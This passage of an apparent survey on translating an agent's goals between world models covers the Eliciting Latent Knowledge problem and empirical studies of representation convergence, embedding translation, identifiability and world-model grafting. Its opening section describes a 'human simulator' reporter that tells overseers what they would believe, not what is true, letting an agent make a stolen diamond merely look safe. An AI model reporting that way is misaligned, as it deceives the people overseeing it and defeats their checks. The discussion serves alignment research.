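The system's model might record what is at each point in space, while a person's model has a single variable for the diamond's location. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the points and reports where it is. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both map states of the system's model to states of the person's model, so either could serve as φ:

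| | Diamond untouched | Clumsy theft | Theft hidden by a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct translator** | Safe | Stolen | Stolen |
| **Human simulator** | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters do equally well in training if people label only the cases they are sure of, but the human simulator does better if people sometimes make mistakes, because it copies them. An agent that used the human simulator as φ would try to make the diamond look safe, like the agent that held a match under its thermometer.

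Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favour the direct translator, and find a possible failure for each one they consider:

- *Complexity.* The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which makes it long. But the direct translator gets longer as the system's model grows, and human reasoning stays the same size.
- *Computing time.* The direct translator can reuse work that the system has already done. It may still be slower if the system's model is huge and the training questions are easy for people.
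- *Reliance on the video.* The system computes the video last, so we could penalise reporters that wait for it. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the system has worked out whether the theft happens.
- *Inconsistency.* People could compare a reporter's answers across similar cases. A reporter might learn to pass these checks without being honest, though Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from watertight.

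Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

These examples show that the penalties can fail, not that they usually will. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the system reasons, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists.

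In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that the wrong reporter can result even when people and the system use the same variables, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a difference in ontology. If the people who grade the answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method with no preference among systems that perform equally well in training may produce one that predicts the graders' verdicts. If the graders make mistakes in training that the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict their verdicts. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that do have a preference, for example because they examine how the system reaches its answers.

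### Whether an automatic method would prove too much

A further argument suggests that no automatic method could be guaranteed to find the right reporter. Suppose a method takes correct answers to a set of easy cases and returns a reporter. The reporter never says "yes, the diamond is safe" when it isn't, and it correctly says yes in at least one new case. Because every yes is reliable, we can add the new cases to the easy set and apply the method again, with a different predictive model if necessary. If we can always find a suitable model, we can repeat this until every case is answered correctly.

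Some of those cases are very strange. In one, a surgical robot would turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the reporter has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. But the easy cases contained only plain factual answers, so it is hard to see how the reporter could have learned this.

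This is not a proof, because nobody has shown that the process would reach the end. Critics also object that the argument begins with cases where the question has a clear factual answer and ends with cases where the answer depends on people's values. If the original set included the strange cases, it was never plausible that a suitable predictive model would always be available. They add that a reporter could answer "unclear" to anything strange. A planner that acted only on a definite yes could then protect the diamond without settling what counts as one.

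Defenders of the argument reply that the reporter would need to know people's values just to recognise which cases are strange. For example, moving, turning and mirroring a dog are all simple geometric changes, but the first two are harmless and mirroring is fatal. The critics seem right that a cautious method could stop early, for instance by answering only what follows logically from the answers it already has. But such a method would be of limited use to an agent whose new model describes most situations in unfamiliar terms.

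### What could single out one translation

The robot, the flexible maps and the diamond need different kinds of evidence:

| | Which end of the corridor | A flexible map that fits random weights | The diamond or its picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared sensors and actions** | Enough if a sensor or motor distinguishes the ends | Not enough, since the map already preserves inputs and outputs | Not enough if the picture fools every sensor |
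| **Simplicity** | No help, since both translations are equally simple | Counts against the map | Could favour either reporter |
| **A restricted class of maps** | No help, since reversing the cells is a linear map | Excludes it, but lets in some features the network doesn't use | Helps only if the class excludes the human simulator |
| **Causal history** | Enough if the robot kept track of one end | Helps if the agent can check what the network uses | Helps, but a picture has many causes |
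| **Human labels** | One label is enough | Exposes it if the labels cover new kinds of case | Not enough if people label only what they can see |

How simple a translation is depends on the language we write it in. In a language with a basic word for "warm until midnight and cold afterwards", the ordinary concept "warm" would need a longer definition. One way to choose the language is to use Lewis's natural properties as its basic terms, but an agent would have to rely on its current physics to identify them.

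Causal history can single out one of several identical things. If an agent watches cup 3 while switching models, the cup it has been watching is still cup 3, even though no description distinguishes that cup from the others. This works only for particular objects the agent has encountered. A goal about diamonds in general also covers diamonds that have never affected the agent, so the agent needs some account of what makes them similar to the ones it knows.

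Labels quickly narrow down translations that differ only by a symmetry. Labelling four of the five cups fixes the fifth, and any label that excludes some of the remaining matchings excludes at least half of them. For the diamond, it matters most which cases people label, because the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video is misleading. Someone would have to open the vault to find out which one the agent has. An agent could also keep every translation that fits its evidence and compare the resulting plans. If the plans are all the same, it doesn't need to choose a translation.

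## Do trained networks that predict alike represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of the input, and computes its output from that list. Two networks can produce similar outputs from very different lists. An agent that replaces one network with another will find φ more easily if their lists tend to be alike. Researchers have recently measured how alike they are.

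Much of this work tests a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

### Shared neighbours

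The numbers in one network's list don't correspond to those in another's, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs had similar lists. They gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture they found its neighbours, the ten other pictures with the most similar lists, then did the same for its caption and counted how many neighbours matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more of its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

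The matches were few, though. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The average overlap was 0.135, or between one and two of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

Some of the reported convergence also came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists, even if the lists are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole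 analysis many times, and counted only similarity above that of 95% of the shuffled runs.

They applied this to 204 pairs of networks. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. With more capable language models, the networks agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

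*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the study joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two networks had in common. Pairs of networks that shared more neighbours also shared more links, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The study then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two networks gave it different relative lengths. Under a rule that removes about three fifths of the credit for a 10% difference, agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for links. The advantage of the more capable networks also shrank, which is more informative than the lower scores because any stricter rule has to lower them.

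This makes some goals safer to carry over than others. A goal of storing each medicine with similar medicines depends only on which items resemble each other. But if an agent scores a room by how far the room's representation is from that of a clean room, it needs the distances themselves, which match much less well between networks.

Comparing ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 is also a coarse test. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, a vision network may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million captioned pictures, the overlap between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. The overlap between two vision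 networks, or between two language models, fell far less in the large collections.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. On another set of pictures, longer captions raised the agreement, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Recent language models that do better on reasoning tests did not match DINOv2 more closely, although the original trend partly continued for text-prediction tests.

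An agent that keeps its camera and replaces only its network can carry over its goals more easily than one that swaps its camera for written reports, because both of its networks learn from pictures. The agent that switches to reports could probably keep the goal of having a car in the drive, but might struggle with the goal of having the car face the road. These tests all use ordinary pictures and text, so they don't show how well the match holds up once an agent starts choosing unusual situations.

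*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similar internal structure doesn't establish what a representation is about. Suppose two networks both group diamonds with good glass copies, and each item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. An agent that wants diamonds still can't use that group to tell diamonds from glass.

### Translating without paired examples

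Search engines often represent a passage of text by a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate embeddings from one model to another without any passage that both models have embedded. Each model embeds a million passages of its own. Small networks then learn to convert both sets of lists into a shared format and back out again. Training favours translations that meet three conditions:

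- A second network cannot distinguish the translated lists from the target model's own lists.
- Translating a list there and back returns the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

These conditions could not have helped the robot in the symmetrical corridor, because both of its translations meet them. They can single out one translation only if the cloud of embeddings has a distinctive shape, as it apparently does for text. Jha and colleagues tested 20 translations between five models on passages like those in training. Out of 8,192 candidates, the translated list was closest to the right one in 82% to 100% of cases. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

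The results for unfamiliar text were much less even. For translation from a model called GTR to one called E5, they were:

| Passages | Average similarity to the right list | Right list is the closest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and encyclopedia answers, as in training | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The average similarity barely changes, but the translation becomes useless for finding a particular record. For medical records, the right list ranked 1,414th on average. Presumably the records are so alike that a translated list can be close to the right one but closer to hundreds of others. An agent with a goal about one patient could not detect this failure from the average similarity. Other pairs of models did better, and translation between GTE and Stella, which were built on the same earlier language model, found the right record every time.

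### Almost the same predictions

For one large family of networks, mathematicians know exactly when matching predictions guarantee matching representations. The family includes most classifiers and language models. For an input x, the network computes a list f(x). It also has a list g(y) for each possible label or next word y, and sets

p(y|x) proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose two such networks have lists of the same length, which vary in every direction, and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then a single invertible linear map turns one network's lists into the other's. Results like this are known as identifiability theorems, and this one would make φ easy to find, because a modest number of examples determines a linear map.

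Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee fails if the probabilities are very close but not identical. In their construction, the first network places its labels around a circle, and the list for each picture points towards the picture's label. The second network places the same labels in a different order. As both networks' label lists get longer, both networks become more certain of each picture's label, so their probabilities get closer. But the two orders stay different, and no linear map turns one into the other. As the label lists grew from length 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of representations never rose above 0.001.

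This can happen because the divergence, which de Blanc also used to look for φ, gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose both networks assign "truck" a probability of 0.9999 for the same picture. The first assigns 0.00009 to "car" and 0.00001 to "ship", and the second reverses these two numbers. The divergence is below 0.0002, even though the first network rates a car nine times as likely as a ship and the second rates it one-ninth as likely.

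Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a stricter distance, based on how the logarithms of the two networks' probabilities differ across all inputs and nearly all labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the lists. This condition is demanding, because with lists of 1,000 numbers the limit is below 1 only if ε is below 0.0005.

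They also trained pairs of networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, representing each photograph with two numbers. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two performed about equally well, but the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so this pair shows only that networks can perform equally well with different representations. In simulations, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, so the worst case may be uncommon in large networks.

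Unlikely outcomes matter more to an agent than to a classifier, because an agent often tries to bring about something that would otherwise be unlikely. Two world models could agree almost perfectly about a room that nobody touches and still disagree about the rare state that the agent is working towards.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all of the variation. The researchers then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Those examples should have been enough for a network that had learned Newton's law, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

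To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the forces it predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

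An agent that wants a weak gravitational force on its satellite couldn't trust this network's force estimates. But the agent could still calculate the satellite's acceleration from three successive predicted positions and multiply it by the satellite's mass. The goal would then depend on the network's predictions, which are good for ordinary orbits, rather than on its internal representation.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Their networks learned to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, and nearly always chose legal ones. When further trained to reconstruct the board, a network often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. An agent's goal of playing legally could carry over to such a network, but the goal of holding most of the board depends on differences between boards that the network may not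 represent.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with gravity to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins lie next to each other, and learned it imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tested how well a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from its internal numbers:

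| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions computes a force, as Newton did, while one given a hundred fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as Kepler did. The two networks have the same training data but different ontologies. The tests show what information someone can read from each network, but they are weaker evidence of what information the network uses.

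For an undisturbed orbit, an agent could recover the force from either network. If the agent fires the satellite's engine, however, the last hundred positions no longer lie on one ellipse. A network that relies on an ellipse should then predict badly until the old positions drop out of its input, while a network that needs only two positions should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the second, Newtonian kind of model generalises to very unfamiliar situations. On ordinary orbits, the network with the longer memory, which relies on an ellipse, predicted better. An agent that chose its new model by accuracy on past data would therefore pick the one whose predictions are more likely to fail after it acts.

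### Planning with parts of two models

Translating a goal from one model to another takes more than high average similarity between them. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans. Its translated goal scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 5 points. The remaining plan is worth nothing, but a translation error gives it a score of 10. The average error is only 0.01 points, yet the agent will always choose the worthless plan.

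Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, test translations by planning with them. They trained world models for five simulated tasks, each with a fixed vision network that processes the camera image and a six-layer predictor that predicts the effects of actions. As training went on, predictors built on two vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, shared more neighbours with one built on DINOv2, but a predictor built on ResNet, which has a different kind of architecture, did not.

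They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters between them. To choose actions, a planner tried 50 sequences, refined them over 30 rounds, and kept the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal. In two navigation tasks, these were the success rates:

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
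| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in 90% and 86% of the wall tasks, and the MAE model did clearly worse. Li and colleagues conclude that an adapter can align two representations but can't supply information that the first half of a joined model didn't pass on. The direction of translation matters here too, since the MAE model works tolerably as the second half but fails as the first.

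The planner's goal in these experiments is a picture of the desired result. The vision network turns the picture into numbers, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result has similar numbers. An agent could carry over such a goal without translating a utility function, by keeping the picture and processing it again with each new vision network. However, a convincing fake would also match the picture, which is a weakness of all goals defined by pictures. A picture also can't express the goal that a sealed envelope contain a cheque.

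### Whether models at different scales should agree

Critics of the convergence hypotheses also point out that physics has no single description from which all the others follow smoothly. Each scale has its own theory with its own kinds of things, and moving from one theory to another can involve a jump. For example, the theory of molecules gives water a perfectly sharp boiling point only if we treat the number of molecules as infinite. The textbook derivation of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules also requires choosing which details to ignore and making an assumption about how the universe began. If physicists work with a patchwork of theories, the critics see no reason to expect every capable learner to arrive at the same ontology.

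They attribute the similarities between today's networks to the training data, which consists of photographs and text that people made at a human scale, with instruments people designed. If they are right, the networks share a picture of the human-scale world, and a system that learned from very different measurements might form a different picture.

Supporters of convergence can reply that some quantities depend more on the world than on the observer. Wentworth and Lorell apply their theorem to the temperature of a gas. If a new model makes the same predictions as the old one and explains how the parts of the gas are related, the theorem implies that it must determine the temperature, whatever scale it describes. They also cite successes in grafting parts of one network onto another as evidence that modern networks largely share their concepts.

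The critics seem right about whole ontologies. The orbit experiments support them, since networks with the same training data became Keplerian or Newtonian depending on how much of the past they could use. The practical successes don't answer the critics' point about data, because those networks learned from similar material. But a goal rarely needs a whole ontology, so an agent that moves from a model of gases to a model of molecules may still be able to keep its goal of a warm room.
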